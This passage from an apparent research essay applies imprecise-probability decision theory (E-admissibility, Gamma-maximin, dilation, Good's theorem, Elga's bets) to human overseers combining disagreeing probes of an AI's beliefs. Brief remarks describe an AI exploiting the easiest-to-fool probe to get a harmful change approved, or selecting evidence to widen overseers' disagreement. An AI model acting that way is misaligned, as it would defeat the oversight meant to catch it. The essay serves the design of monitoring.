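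Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, connect this to a theorem that David Pearce published in 1984. If no probability function makes an option best, some random mixture of the other options has a higher expected utility in every state of the world. The coin toss therefore weakens the case for review as the cautious choice, because tossing the coin protects better against the worst case.

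If overseers may randomise, the decision rules disagree much less about review. Maximality excludes review because the coin toss does better under every probability in the range. Gamma-maximin and minimax regret both select the coin toss, which has a worst case of 0.5 and a maximum regret of 0.25.

But overseers may be unable or unwilling to randomise. A company, for example, would struggle to justify to its customers checking a security claim by tossing a coin. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, doubts that an unavailable mixture should count against an available option. A defender of E-admissibility can answer that the coin only illustrates the problem, because even without it, everyone who adopted a probability in the range would prefer some verdict to review, although they would disagree about which.

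Randomising also exposes an inconsistency in Gamma-maximin. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a colleague treats the claim as false or the overseers handle it themselves, and the overseers must say in advance whether they would treat it as true or send it to review. If they plan to treat it as true, the arrangement is worth 0.5. If they plan to review it, the arrangement is worth $0.5(1 - p) + 0.2$, which could be as low as 0.325. Gamma-maximin therefore recommends planning to treat the claim as true. Yet without the colleague, it recommends review, which is worth at least 0.4, over treating the claim as true, which could be worth as little as 0.25.

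Schervish and colleagues note that Gamma-maximin violates the independence principle, which says that adding the same chance of the same alternative to two options shouldn't reverse a preference between them. They also note that the distinction between E-admissible and inadmissible options respects the principle. Gamma-maximin's violation also causes trouble when people make several choices in sequence.

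### Does the convex hull make review defensible?

Now suppose review takes up less time and is worth 0.6.

| Probability of the claim | Treat as true | Treat as false | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (first probe) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 (their average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 (second probe) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

Review is best whenever the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. The convex hull of the two probes' probabilities contains these values, so review is E-admissible. If the credal set contains only the two probes' probabilities, review is not E-admissible, because under each probe one of the verdicts is worth 0.75, more than review. Whether E-admissibility permits abstention therefore depends on taking the convex hull, which may seem a technicality.

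None of the other five rules is sensitive to this step. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, meaning that

$$E_{\lambda p_1 + (1-\lambda) p_2}(a) = \lambda E_{p_1}(a) + (1 - \lambda) E_{p_2}(a)$$

An option's lowest and highest expected utilities over the hull therefore each occur at one of the original probes. The same is true of the difference in expected utility between two options, so an option that beats another under both probes also beats it throughout the hull. An option's maximum regret also occurs at one of the probes, because its regret under a weighted average of their probabilities never exceeds the same weighted average of its regrets under each probe.

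Pearce's theorem doesn't justify excluding review here. Let $q$ be the probability with which overseers treat the claim as true when they choose a verdict at random. They beat review's 0.6 under the first probe only if $q$ is below 0.3, and under the second only if $q$ is above 0.7, so no mixture of the verdicts is better than review under both probes.

The hull seems the better choice for a single claim. Overseers who think that one of the two probes is right, and give the second a 30% to 70% chance of being that one, have a credence between 0.4 and 0.6 and should choose review. Either probe's probability alone would make review unnecessary, but these overseers don't know which probe is right. A rule that forbids review in this case forbids it to the people who are most uncertain about the probes.

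Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Two medical experts disagree about whether a patient has an allergy and also about tomorrow's weather. The first gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and sun 0.2, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both think the allergy and the weather are independent. One treatment has a value of 1 if the patient has no allergy, and another has a value of 1 if the patient has one. A third plan gives the first treatment if it is cloudy and the second if it is sunny, with 0.01 subtracted from the value either way.

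| | First expert | Second expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for no allergy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment for allergy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would let the weather decide, but doing so is best under the average of their probabilities, which makes it E-admissible for the convex hull. Seidenfeld and colleagues treat this as an objection to convex sets, because both experts agree that the weather is irrelevant to the allergy.

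The arithmetic resembles that of review at 0.6, but letting the weather decide looks attractive only because averaging makes the allergy and the weather dependent. Elkin and Wheeler raised the same problem with their example of a coin and rain. Review, by contrast, depends only on the probability of one claim. Overseers can therefore use the hull for one claim at a time, but should check any option that depends on several unrelated claims and is best only under a mixture.

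### What separates maximality from E-admissibility

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree if there are only two options. In the original software case, the options are to approve the change or block it, and both rules permit either one. Walley proved, and Schervish and colleagues restate, that the rules also agree if the options include all random mixtures and the credal set is convex and closed (it contains its own boundary). The convex hull of a finite number of probes is always convex and closed.

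Both conditions matter. If the set contains only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, a 50/50 toss between the verdicts is maximal but not E-admissible, since under each probe's probability one verdict is worth 0.75 and the toss only 0.5. Schervish and colleagues also construct a convex set with part of its boundary missing, for which an option is never best even though no mixture beats it under every probability in the set.

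De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, identifies the principles that separate the two rules. He studies choice functions, which take any finite menu of options and return the ones that remain acceptable. He starts with conditions that he calls Archimedean. Roughly, they require that an option drops out only if something else on the menu is better by a definite margin, and that adding the same payoff to every option changes nothing. He then considers two further axioms:

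- *Mixing*: if some combination of the options on a menu is better than the status quo, at least one of the options themselves must be.
- *Binariness*: an option is acceptable on a menu exactly when it is acceptable in a choice between it and each of the other options alone.

De Bock proves that an Archimedean choice function satisfies mixing exactly when it is the E-admissibility rule for some set of probability functions, and satisfies binariness exactly when it is the maximality rule for some such set. If it satisfies both, it maximises expected utility under a single probability function.

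The case with review at 0.4 shows why no rule with a genuine range can satisfy both axioms. Review is acceptable against each verdict alone, so binariness requires it to remain acceptable on the full menu. But a mixture of the verdicts beats review, so the mixing axiom requires at least one verdict to beat it too, which would exclude review from the acceptable options.

Philosophers disagree about which axiom to give up. Bradley prefers maximality, partly because E-admissibility violates what he calls union consistency, the principle that an option acceptable on each of two menus should stay acceptable on the combined menu. Seidenfeld and colleagues favour a version of E-admissibility that also works for non-convex sets, and show that under it any two different sets of probability functions lead to different choices on some menu. Under maximality, two different sets can lead to the same choices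 on every menu. For overseers, the choice between maximality and E-admissibility matters less than the choice between either rule and Gamma-maximin. If the credal set is a hull, maximality and E-admissibility disagree only about options that are worse than some random mixture of the others.

Schervish and colleagues also prove that Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all protect against one kind of sure loss. A bet is favourable under a rule if the rule requires taking it when the only alternative is not to bet. Under each of the three rules, no finite collection of favourable bets can lose money in every possible state. If a collection did, every probability function in the set would give it a negative expected value, and so would give at least one of its bets a negative expected value. But a bet with a negative expected value under some function in the set isn't favourable under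 any of the three rules.

### Does E-admissibility permit too much?

In the example with review at 0.4, E-admissibility permits overseers to treat the claim as true or as false, which isn't much help if they have to choose between the two. The rule becomes less helpful as the range widens. If the range is 0 to 1, an option is E-admissible unless some mixture of the others beats it in every state.

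Bradley argues that we should expect less of a decision rule. People can use a rule to reject some options without claiming that the rest are equally good, just as a vegetarian can rule out the meat dishes on a menu without having decided what to order. He concludes that maximality is a necessary condition for a rational choice and that every stricter rule he examined has some flaw. Troffaes adds that the permissive rules are useful because they leave fewer options when beliefs are more precise. Overseers can therefore take a long list of permitted options as a sign that their evidence doesn't settle the matter. But they still have to act, so they need some way to choose from the list.

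Levi first removes the options that aren't E-admissible, then applies a secondary rule that compares the worst cases of those that remain, among other considerations. For the original software change, this means blocking it. With review at 0.4, comparing worst cases doesn't help, because both verdicts have a worst case of 0.25.

Bradley reports another problem with the combined rule. It can make a choice depend on an option that nobody takes. Suppose overseers can only treat the claim as true or send it to review. Both options are E-admissible, and review has the better worst case, so they choose review. Now add the option of treating the claim as false, but make it worth 0.95 if the claim is false, slightly less than before. Under every probability, at least one of the two verdicts is now worth at least 0.487, so review is no longer E-admissible. Treating the claim as true has a worst case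 of 0.25, compared with 0.2375 for treating it as false, so the overseers now treat the claim as true. Adding an option they don't take has changed their choice.

Minimax regret usually gives a single answer but has a similar defect. In a choice between review and treating the claim as true, the maximum regrets are 0.35 and 0.15, so treating it as true wins. By symmetry, treating it as false also wins when review is the only alternative. But when all three options are available, review wins. Bradley nevertheless thinks the rule deserves more attention. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) uses regret for the more modest task of selecting a list of options no longer than a fixed limit. This would suit overseers who can present a manager with two or three options but not ten.

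Another approach is to measure how E-admissible each option is. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a rule between maximality and E-admissibility. As with maximality, an option may match different rivals under different probabilities, but these probabilities must lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the rule is E-admissibility, and with a large enough $\varepsilon$ it is maximality. If the credal set represents a committee of experts, $\varepsilon$ limits how far the experts who support an option may disagree.

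In the probe example, review is worth 0.4, so it does at least as well as treating the claim as true when the probability is at most 0.4, and at least as well as treating it as false when the probability is at least 0.6. The gap between these thresholds is 0.2. If review were worth 0.49, the gap would be only 0.02, and excluding review would seem pedantic. An overseer who values a human check for reasons not included in the payoffs could reasonably accept a small gap.

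Jansen and colleagues also measure the extent of an E-admissible option, which is the size of the set of probabilities that make it best. In the original software case, approving the change is best from 0.667 to 0.75, an extent of about 0.08, and blocking it is best from 0.25 to 0.667, an extent of about 0.42. This favours blocking. But the comparison in effect gives equal weight to every part of the range, like the even spread of credence that Joyce objected to. It also depends on the endpoints, so adding a probe with an output of 0.05 would make blocking look even better, whether or not the probe was accurate.

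The post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* raises an objection to all of these rules. It describes someone with a range of 0.3 to 0.4 who doesn't yet know which decision they will face. All problems with three options and whole-number payoffs up to some maximum are equally likely, and if a rule permits several options, the person picks one at random. Each rule tested, including Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility, does worse by its own standard than maximising expected utility with the midpoint, 0.35.

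The random picks may cause part of the disadvantage, and overseers could avoid them by using the midpoint as a secondary rule. But the midpoint doesn't always favour one verdict, and it depends heavily on which probes are in the set. The midpoint of a range from 0.25 to 0.75 is 0.5, which leaves the two verdicts tied. Adding a probe that outputs 0.05 moves the midpoint to 0.4, which favours treating the claim as false.

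### Does Gamma-maximin let one probe decide?

Suppose twenty probes assign a claim a probability of 0.9, one assigns it 0.3, and review is again worth 0.4. Treating the claim as true is then worth 0.3 in the worst case, so under Gamma-maximin the overseers choose review. At the twenty probes' probability, treating the claim as true is worth 0.9, more than twice as much as review, but this doesn't affect the decision.

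Minimax regret handles this case better. Treating the claim as true falls short of the best option by at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, under the outlier. Review falls short by 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 under the other probes, so minimax regret recommends treating the claim as true. Under E-admissibility, the outlier makes treating the claim as false permissible, although it is the worst of the three options under the other 20 probes.

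Bradley gives a more extreme example with a coin of completely unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny amount whatever happens. The coin might never land heads, so the second bet has the better worst case and Gamma-maximin selects it. The first bet is far better unless the coin is almost certain to land the same way every time.

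Overseers also risk counting the same caution twice. The payoffs for the software change already set the loss from a bad approval at twice the gain from a good one, which is why approval needs a probability above 2/3. If overseers also use the lowest probability in the range, they require every probe to give a probability above 2/3. They may want this extra margin, but they should choose it knowingly.

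The best defence of Gamma-maximin is that some situations are adversarial. Troffaes describes it as the best strategy in a game against an opponent who picks the probability function from the set to minimise the player's expected gain. That assumption is odd for a coin toss but more reasonable for an AI that might be trying to get a harmful change approved and could exploit whichever probe is easiest to fool.

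Some rules are less pessimistic. One, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. If review is worth 0.4 and the probability ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, a weight of $\lambda$ on the worst case makes each verdict worth $0.75 - 0.5\lambda$, so review scores highest only if $\lambda$ is above 0.7. However, the evidence doesn't determine $\lambda$. Bradley also points out that rules based only on the worst and best cases rank two options equally when they share both, even if one is at least as good under every probability and better under some.

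Overseers can instead remove unreliable probes from the set before they apply any rule. Bradley mentions a version of Gamma-maximin, by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, that accounts for the reliability of each probability function. For probes, the natural measure of reliability is relative likelihood on the trusted labels. If the probe that outputs 0.3 does badly on those labels, overseers can drop it, and all six rules then recommend treating the claim as true.

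Disagreeing with the other twenty probes isn't a good enough reason to drop a probe, since those twenty could be near-copies that track human opinion. If all 21 do equally well on the trusted labels, the outlier stays in the set. The overseers then have to decide how much weight to give it, and different decision rules give it different weights.

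## Can new evidence make the range wider?

Overseers whose probes disagree will usually want more evidence, so they need a rule for adding it to a credal set. The standard rule is to update every member separately by Bayes' theorem. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the credal set and $E$ the evidence, the new set is

$$\mathcal{C}_E = \{\,p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in \mathcal{C},\ p(E) > 0\,\}$$

In the earlier example, passing the automated test of the access controls changed the range of 0.25 to 0.75 into 0.4375 to 0.875. A failure would change it into 0.125 to 0.5625. Either way, the range gets slightly narrower.

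Other evidence widens a range whatever the result. Suppose two probes both give a well-established claim, S1, a probability of 0.9, but the first gives another claim, S2, a probability of 0.25 and the second gives it 0.75. S1 and S2 are independent under both probes' probabilities. A consistency check then reveals only whether S1 and S2 have the same truth value.

Let $q$ be the probability of S2. The claims match if both are true, which has probability $0.9q$, or if both are false, which has probability $0.1(1-q)$. By Bayes' theorem,

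$$p(S_1 \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.9q}{0.9q + 0.1(1-q)}, \qquad p(S_1 \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.9(1-q)}{0.9(1-q) + 0.1q}$$

| | First probe ($q$ = 0.25) | Second probe ($q$ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a match | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| S1 before the check | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S1 after a match | 0.75 | 0.964 |
| S1 after a mismatch | 0.964 | 0.75 |
| S2 after a match | 0.75 | 0.964 |
| S2 after a mismatch | 0.036 | 0.25 |

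The overseers started with a probability of exactly 0.9 for S1, and whichever result comes back, they end up with a range of 0.75 to 0.964. This is dilation, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman first studied systematically in 1993. By their strict definition, an experiment dilates a claim $A$ if, for every possible result $B$,

$$\underline{P}(A \mid B) < \underline{P}(A) \le \overline{P}(A) < \overline{P}(A \mid B)$$

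Walley's standard example is more extreme. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way, such as always matching it or always landing opposite. The probability that the first toss landed heads is initially 0.5, but anyone who then sees only the second toss, whether heads or tails, has a range of 0 to 1.

### What causes dilation?

A result changes the probability of a claim by a factor that measures the dependence between them:

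$$p(A \mid B) = p(A) \times \frac{p(A \text{ and } B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}$$

The fraction is 1 if $A$ and $B$ are independent, above 1 if $B$ makes $A$ more likely, and below 1 if $B$ makes $A$ less likely. For S1 and a match, it is 0.83 under the first probe and 1.07 under the second. The probes agree about S1, but a match is evidence against it under the first probe and for it under the second.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, show that an experiment can strictly dilate a claim only if every possible result lowers the claim's probability in the members where its new probability is lowest, and raises it in the members where its new probability is highest. The automated test therefore can't dilate the claim about the access controls, because a pass raises that claim's probability in every member.

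If a claim starts with a precise probability, a yes/no check will dilate it if the probes disagree about which way the evidence points. If the claim already has a range, the disagreement must also be strong enough. Suppose the first probe gives S1 a probability of 0.85 and the second gives it 0.95, with S2 as before. A match widens the range to 0.65–0.98, but a mismatch narrows it to 0.86–0.94. Because only one result widens the range, this isn't dilation. If the probes gave S1 0.89 and 0.91 instead, both results would widen the range.

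These figures pair each probe's output for S1 with its output for S2. If overseers had only the separate intervals, 0.85 to 0.95 for S1 and 0.25 to 0.75 for S2, and allowed every combination, S1's range would become 0.65 to 0.98 after either result. Reporting only the intervals can therefore cause dilation that the full outputs would have avoided.

However, choosing probes carefully cannot rule out dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that if a credal set gives a range for even one statement, dilation will occur somewhere once the set also covers independent coin tosses with suitable known chances. For example, the statement "this fair coin lands heads exactly if S2 is true" has a probability of 0.5 under both probes. After the toss, its range is 0.25 to 0.75, whichever side came up. Dilation also occurs in the theory of lower previsions, which starts from the prices at which someone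 would buy gambles. That theory, which Wheeler discusses in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, does avoid the other updating anomalies that critics have raised.

### Kinds of independence

The most striking examples of dilation seem to involve events that have nothing to do with each other. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, argue that these examples conflate different kinds of independence. Two events are completely stochastically independent if they are independent under every probability function in the set. An event is epistemically irrelevant to a claim if learning whether it happened doesn't change the claim's lower and upper probabilities, even if the probabilities given by individual functions change. The two conditions are equivalent for a single probability function but not for a set, where one event can be irrelevant to another without the reverse being true.

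Pedersen and Wheeler illustrate the difference with a thick coin that lands on its black side with probability 0.3, on its white side with probability 0.3 and on its edge with probability 0.4. After each toss, someone announces the colour, but if the coin lands on its edge, they choose black or white for reasons they don't disclose. The probability of hearing "black" is between 0.3 and 0.7, whatever the previous announcement was. So one announcement is irrelevant to the range for the next, although the two may well depend on each other.

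If a claim and the result of a check are completely stochastically independent, the check can't dilate the claim's probability range. In the example above, S1 is completely stochastically independent of S2 but not of a match.

Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed an exact condition for dilation. It extends Wasserman and Seidenfeld's condition to all members that give the claim a new probability close to the lowest or highest, as well as those that give it the lowest or highest itself. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that the extended condition is necessary but not sufficient. Their counterexample uses the convex hull of two probability functions and an experiment with two possible results.

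| Probability of the claim | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| After result 1 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| After result 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

Each result means something very different under the two functions, and the proposed condition holds. But after result 1 the lower end of the range rises from 0.25 to 0.27, so the experiment doesn't dilate the claim. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already given a correct exact condition for experiments with two possible results.

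### Wider for one claim, narrower overall

Dilation concerns one claim at a time. The check that widens S1's range also narrows S2's, from a width of 0.5 to about 0.21. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, therefore propose measuring overall disagreement by the largest difference between any two members on any statement:

$$d(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{p,\,p' \in \mathcal{C}}\ \max_A\ |p(A) - p'(A)|$$

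They say an experiment distends the set if $d$ increases after every possible result. In the example with S1 and S2, $d$ falls from 0.5 to 0.21 after either result, so the probes are closer together overall even though S1 has dilated.

Stewart and Nielsen prove that dilation and distention can each occur without the other. In one of their examples, two probability functions differ by at most 0.1 on any statement. One of an experiment's two possible results raises this maximum to 0.167 and the other raises it to 0.107, yet no experiment dilates any statement. Overseers who care about many claims at once should therefore track $d$ as well as each claim's range. Stewart and Nielsen also point out that someone who wants to keep a group from reaching consensus could choose an experiment that distends its opinions. An AI that selects the evidence for its overseers might likewise be able to choose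 evidence that distends their probes' probabilities.

### White's coin puzzle

In 2010, the philosopher Roger White presented a puzzle that he thought refuted imprecise credences. You have no idea whether some statement X is true, but a friend knows. The friend takes a fair coin and writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You can't see which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

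You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so heads and X must have the same probability. Before the toss, heads had a probability of 0.5 and X had a range of nearly 0 to 1. White argues that seeing "X" gives you no evidence about X or about heads, since you don't know whether "X" is on the heads side. If neither probability should change and the two must now be equal, your credence in X should have been 0.5 all along.

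Updating member by member gives a different answer. Under a member that gives X the probability $x$,

$$p(\text{heads} \mid \text{“X” faces up}) = \frac{0.5x}{0.5x + 0.5(1-x)} = x$$

The probability of heads therefore now has the same range as the probability of X. If "not X" faces up, the new probability of heads is $1-x$, and its range is again nearly 0 to 1.

James Joyce replied in 2011 that a result can be uninformative either because it is independent of a claim or because you don't know how it bears on the claim. Seeing "X" makes heads more likely if X is probably true and less likely if X is probably false. Treating the result as independent of heads means assuming that $x$ is 0.5, which someone with no idea about X hasn't accepted.

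Frequencies support Joyce. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of claims like S1 and S2, and the first claim is true in 900 of them. If a quarter of the second claims are true, we should expect about 300 matches, with the first claim true in 225 of them, or 75%. If three quarters are true, we should expect about 700 matches, with the first claim true in 675, or 96.4%. Overseers who still gave the first claim a probability of 0.9 after every match would be wrong in both cases, because 0.9 is the frequency among all 1,000 pairs, and they need the frequency among the matched pairs.

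So the wider range is correct, and the uncertainty behind it isn't new. Even before the check, the probability that S1 is true and matches S2 ranged from 0.225 to 0.675. In a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that updating only reveals imprecision that was already there, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed. The check also makes it more useful to verify S2. Originally the overseers would have learned nothing about S1 by doing so, but once they know whether the two match, verifying S2 would settle S1 too.

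Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Roughly, the principle is that if you know what credence you will rationally have after learning more, you should have it already. In White's puzzle, you know that your credence in heads will have a range of nearly 0 to 1 whichever side faces up, but also that the coin is fair. Topey concludes that defenders of imprecise credences must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept precise credences in this case.

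One possible reply is that the two future ranges only look the same. After a match, the first probe gives S1 a probability of 0.75 and the second gives it 0.964, while after a mismatch these values are reversed. Each probe satisfies the principle because its current probability is the weighted average of its future ones (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.964 = 0.9). This reply applies the principle to the members of the set and not to the range as a whole, which a defender would have to justify.

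Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right. On their view, the coin and the announcement depend on each other, but a believer can still consistently treat the announcement as irrelevant to heads and stay at 0.5. They discuss a repeated betting game in which someone does this and makes every guess by tossing another fair coin. The player's expected loss is zero whatever the unknown chances are, but only because the guesses are random. If the player always guessed heads, for example, an opponent who knew this could win in the long run. Yet anyone who really thought heads had a 50% chance should be just as happy to always guess heads.

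### Would overseers pay to avoid free evidence?

The wider range can lead to worse decisions even if it is correct. Suppose accepting S1 is worth 1 if it is true and −4 if it is false, and rejecting it is worth 0. Accepting then has an expected utility of $5p - 4$, where $p$ is the probability of S1. Before the check, this expected utility is 0.5, so the overseers should accept S1. After either result, it ranges from −0.25 to 0.82, so under Gamma-maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility, they should reject S1. Overseers who foresee this expect a utility of 0.5 without the check and 0 with it. They should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.5 in utility to avoid the check, even though running it takes no resources.

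This conflicts with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Someone who has precise credences and maximises expected utility can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, set out the proof. Let $f(j,k)$ be the probability of result $k$ multiplied by the expected utility of option $j$ after that result. Someone who waits for the evidence can choose the best option for each result, but someone who decides first has to choose one option for all of them. Therefore

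$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \ \ge\ \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

Evidence counts as free here only if learning it doesn't change the options or the value of their outcomes. The ending of a detective novel, for example, isn't free evidence, because learning it spoils the book.

Good's theorem applies to each probe's probabilities taken alone. Under the first probe, the best plan is to reject S1 after a match and accept it after a mismatch, which is worth 0.7 × 0.821 = 0.575. Under the second, the best plan is the reverse, also worth 0.575. The check is therefore worth 0.075 under either probe, but someone following Gamma-maximin would give up some value to avoid it.

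Bradley and Steele explain a similar case by comparing the credal set to a committee. Each member would welcome the evidence if she alone controlled the later decision. But she knows that the committee uses Gamma-maximin and will turn down the bet whatever it learns, so she prefers not to get the evidence. The explanation assumes that the committee can't commit in advance to a plan for each result.

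Bradley and Steele cite earlier examples of paying to avoid free evidence from Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern (2004), and from Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (2008), who called such a payment "negative tuition". According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Grünwald and Halpern proposed working out, case by case, whether the expected benefit justifies updating a given claim on a given piece of evidence. This needs second-order probabilities, which defenders of sets of probabilities were trying to avoid. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that after researchers found dilation in an expert system (a program that reasons from specialist knowledge), one suggestion was not to collect the information that causes it. Overseers who did this would give up the narrower range for S2.

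Bradley and Steele instead defend maximality. They prove that under this rule, looking at free evidence is always permissible. After each result, the option that is best under any one member of the credal set is maximal, so the overseers might choose it. By Good's theorem, looking therefore has at least one possible expected utility under each member that is at least as high as that of not looking. Bradley and Steele conclude that no plausible rule for credal sets does better. E-admissibility gives the same guarantee, but Gamma-maximin doesn't.

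In the example, maximality permits both accepting and rejecting S1 after either result. Under the first probe, the four possible combinations of choices have expected values of −0.075, 0, 0.5 and 0.575. Overseers who accept S1 whatever the result get 0.5, the same as if they had accepted it without the check.

However, maximality also permits not looking, and even paying not to look. By Bradley and Steele's method, it rules out a payment only if what remains after it is worth less than the worst of the four combinations. Since 0.5 − 0.575 = −0.075, overseers may pay up to 0.575 to avoid the check, which is more than the 0.5 they expect from accepting S1. Similarly, the bet in Bradley and Steele's own example is worth 1, but maximality permits paying anything below 1.5 to avoid the evidence. Their theorem shows that imprecise credences don't force anyone to avoid free evidence, but overseers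 would still need a further rule requiring them to look.

### Can the outputs of probes dilate?

To update on a match, overseers need each probe's probability that S1 and S2 are both true. Probes normally give only separate probabilities for S1 and S2, so overseers have to get the joint probability another way.

They can assume independence, as in the example. They can also use only the limits that the laws of probability impose. Pedersen and Wheeler state these for any two events:

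$$\max\{0,\ p(A) + p(B) - 1\} \ \le\ p(A \text{ and } B) \ \le\ \min\{p(A),\ p(B)\}$$

If the first probe gives S1 0.9 and S2 0.25, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25. S1 then has a range of 0.71 to 1 if the two statements' truth values match, and 0.88 to 1 if they don't. Both ranges extend above and below 0.9, so S1 dilates even with a single probe and no disagreement. With both probes, the range is 0.71 to 1 after either result. This dilation arises because nobody ran the probes on "S1 and S2", and overseers may be able to reduce it by doing so.

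But the result is sensitive to small errors in that output. Under independence, the first probe should give "S1 and S2" a probability of 0.225, which makes the probability of S1 0.75 after a match. If the probe gave 0.175 instead, the probability of S1 after a match would be 0.875. Errors of this size are plausible, because Dies and colleagues found that making calibrated probes coherent typically required adjustments of about 0.05 per number in some subjects. Some apparent dilation could therefore be noise in the probes.

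Overseers might prefer to add the result of the check to the text and run the probes again. This isn't Bayesian updating, because the new outputs need not match the conditional probabilities implied by the old ones. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues found that even an irrelevant preceding sentence could change a probe's output. If the range widens, overseers should also run the probes with the opposite result in the text, because dilation requires the range to widen for both results.

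If overseers used the check to remove any probe with a relative likelihood below 0.5, they would become more confident in S1 whatever the result, and they could know this before running the check. A match has a probability of 0.3 under the first probe and 0.7 under the second. After a match, the first probe has a relative likelihood of 3/7, or about 0.43, so overseers would remove it, leaving S1 at 0.964. After a mismatch, they would remove the second probe, again leaving S1 at 0.964. Adjusting the probes' weights instead avoids this problem. If the weights start equal, a match changes them to 0.3 and 0.7, and the weighted average for S1 stays at 0.9.

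## Do ranges lead to incoherent choices over a series of decisions?

So far, overseers have made one decision at a time. The best-known argument against imprecise credences, by Elga, needs two in a row. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 if it is false.

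The person knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H in between. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5 dollars, because one bet wins 15 dollars and the other loses 10 whether or not H is true. Someone who is confident about H may sensibly take only one. But refusing both earns nothing, which is always worse than taking both. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would take at least one bet.

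If $p$ is the probability of H, the expected values are

$$E(A) = -10p + 15(1-p) = 15 - 25p, \qquad E(B) = 15p - 10(1-p) = 25p - 10$$

Someone who maximises expected utility with a precise credence $p$ takes bet A if $p$ is below 0.6 and bet B if $p$ is above 0.4. Every value of $p$ meets at least one of these conditions, so they never refuse both bets.

Now suppose the person's probability for H ranges from 0.25 to 0.75.

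| | $p$ = 0.25 | $p$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | 8.75 | −3.75 |
| Bet B only | −3.75 | 8.75 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Each bet on its own has an expected value between −3.75 and 8.75. An agent using gamma-maximin declines both, because the lowest expected value, −3.75, is below 0. E-admissibility permits declining bet A, since the probability might be 0.75, and bet B, since it might be 0.25. Elga's example uses a range of 0.1 to 0.8, but he notes that a similar pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence.

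Overseers could easily face the same pattern. Let H be the claim that a software change leaves the access controls intact, and suppose the two probes again give it probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. On Monday, one reviewer decides whether to book a repair team, which gains 15 if the controls are damaged and loses 10 if they are intact. On Tuesday, another reviewer decides whether to release a product that relies on the controls, which gains 15 if they are intact and loses 10 if they are damaged. If these values add up, doing both gains 5 whether or not the controls are intact. But two cautious reviewers who each consider only their own decision will do neither.

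### The ways out that Elga considers

One response, which Levi gave, is that a rational person may refuse both bets. He saw no obligation to use the same probability in two separate choices. Elga finds this implausible, but admits he has no further argument and can only invite readers to imagine the case vividly.

Under a strict rule, people would bet as if they had one particular probability. Under the midpoint rule, for example, someone with a range of 0.25 to 0.75 bets as if H had a probability of 0.5, so each bet is worth 2.5 and they take both. Minimax regret gives the same result as the midpoint rule whenever there are only two options and one uncertain claim, so someone using it also takes both. Elga objects that such rules defeat the purpose of having a range. If the evidence doesn't support a probability of exactly 0.5, it would be odd for the evidence to require someone to value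 a ticket that pays 100 dollars if H is true at exactly 50 dollars.

People who follow the midpoint rule may also bet in ways that no precise probabilities would justify. Elga (2012) credits this point to the philosopher Sarah Moss in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. In the earlier example of three weather forecasts, the midpoints for rain, sun and cloud added up to 1.2, so someone who bet by them would pay 1.20 for three tickets, exactly one of which pays 1.

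Elga then looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still leaves bet B optional when it comes alone. He finds three candidates:

- *Narrowing*: acting on a range shrinks it. Refusing bet A narrows the range to 0.6–0.75, where bet B is worth at least 5, so the person takes it.
- *Planning*: someone who refuses bet A forms a plan to take bet B and carries it out, without any change in belief.
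- *Sequences*: each refusal is permissible, but the sequence of two refusals isn't.

Narrowing makes people change their minds without new evidence. In Elga's example, someone unsure about the weather would become confident that it would rain by putting on a poncho, or that it would stay dry by putting on a suede jacket. In the oversight case, Tuesday's reviewer would have to trust the access controls more because Monday's reviewer hadn't booked a repair team.

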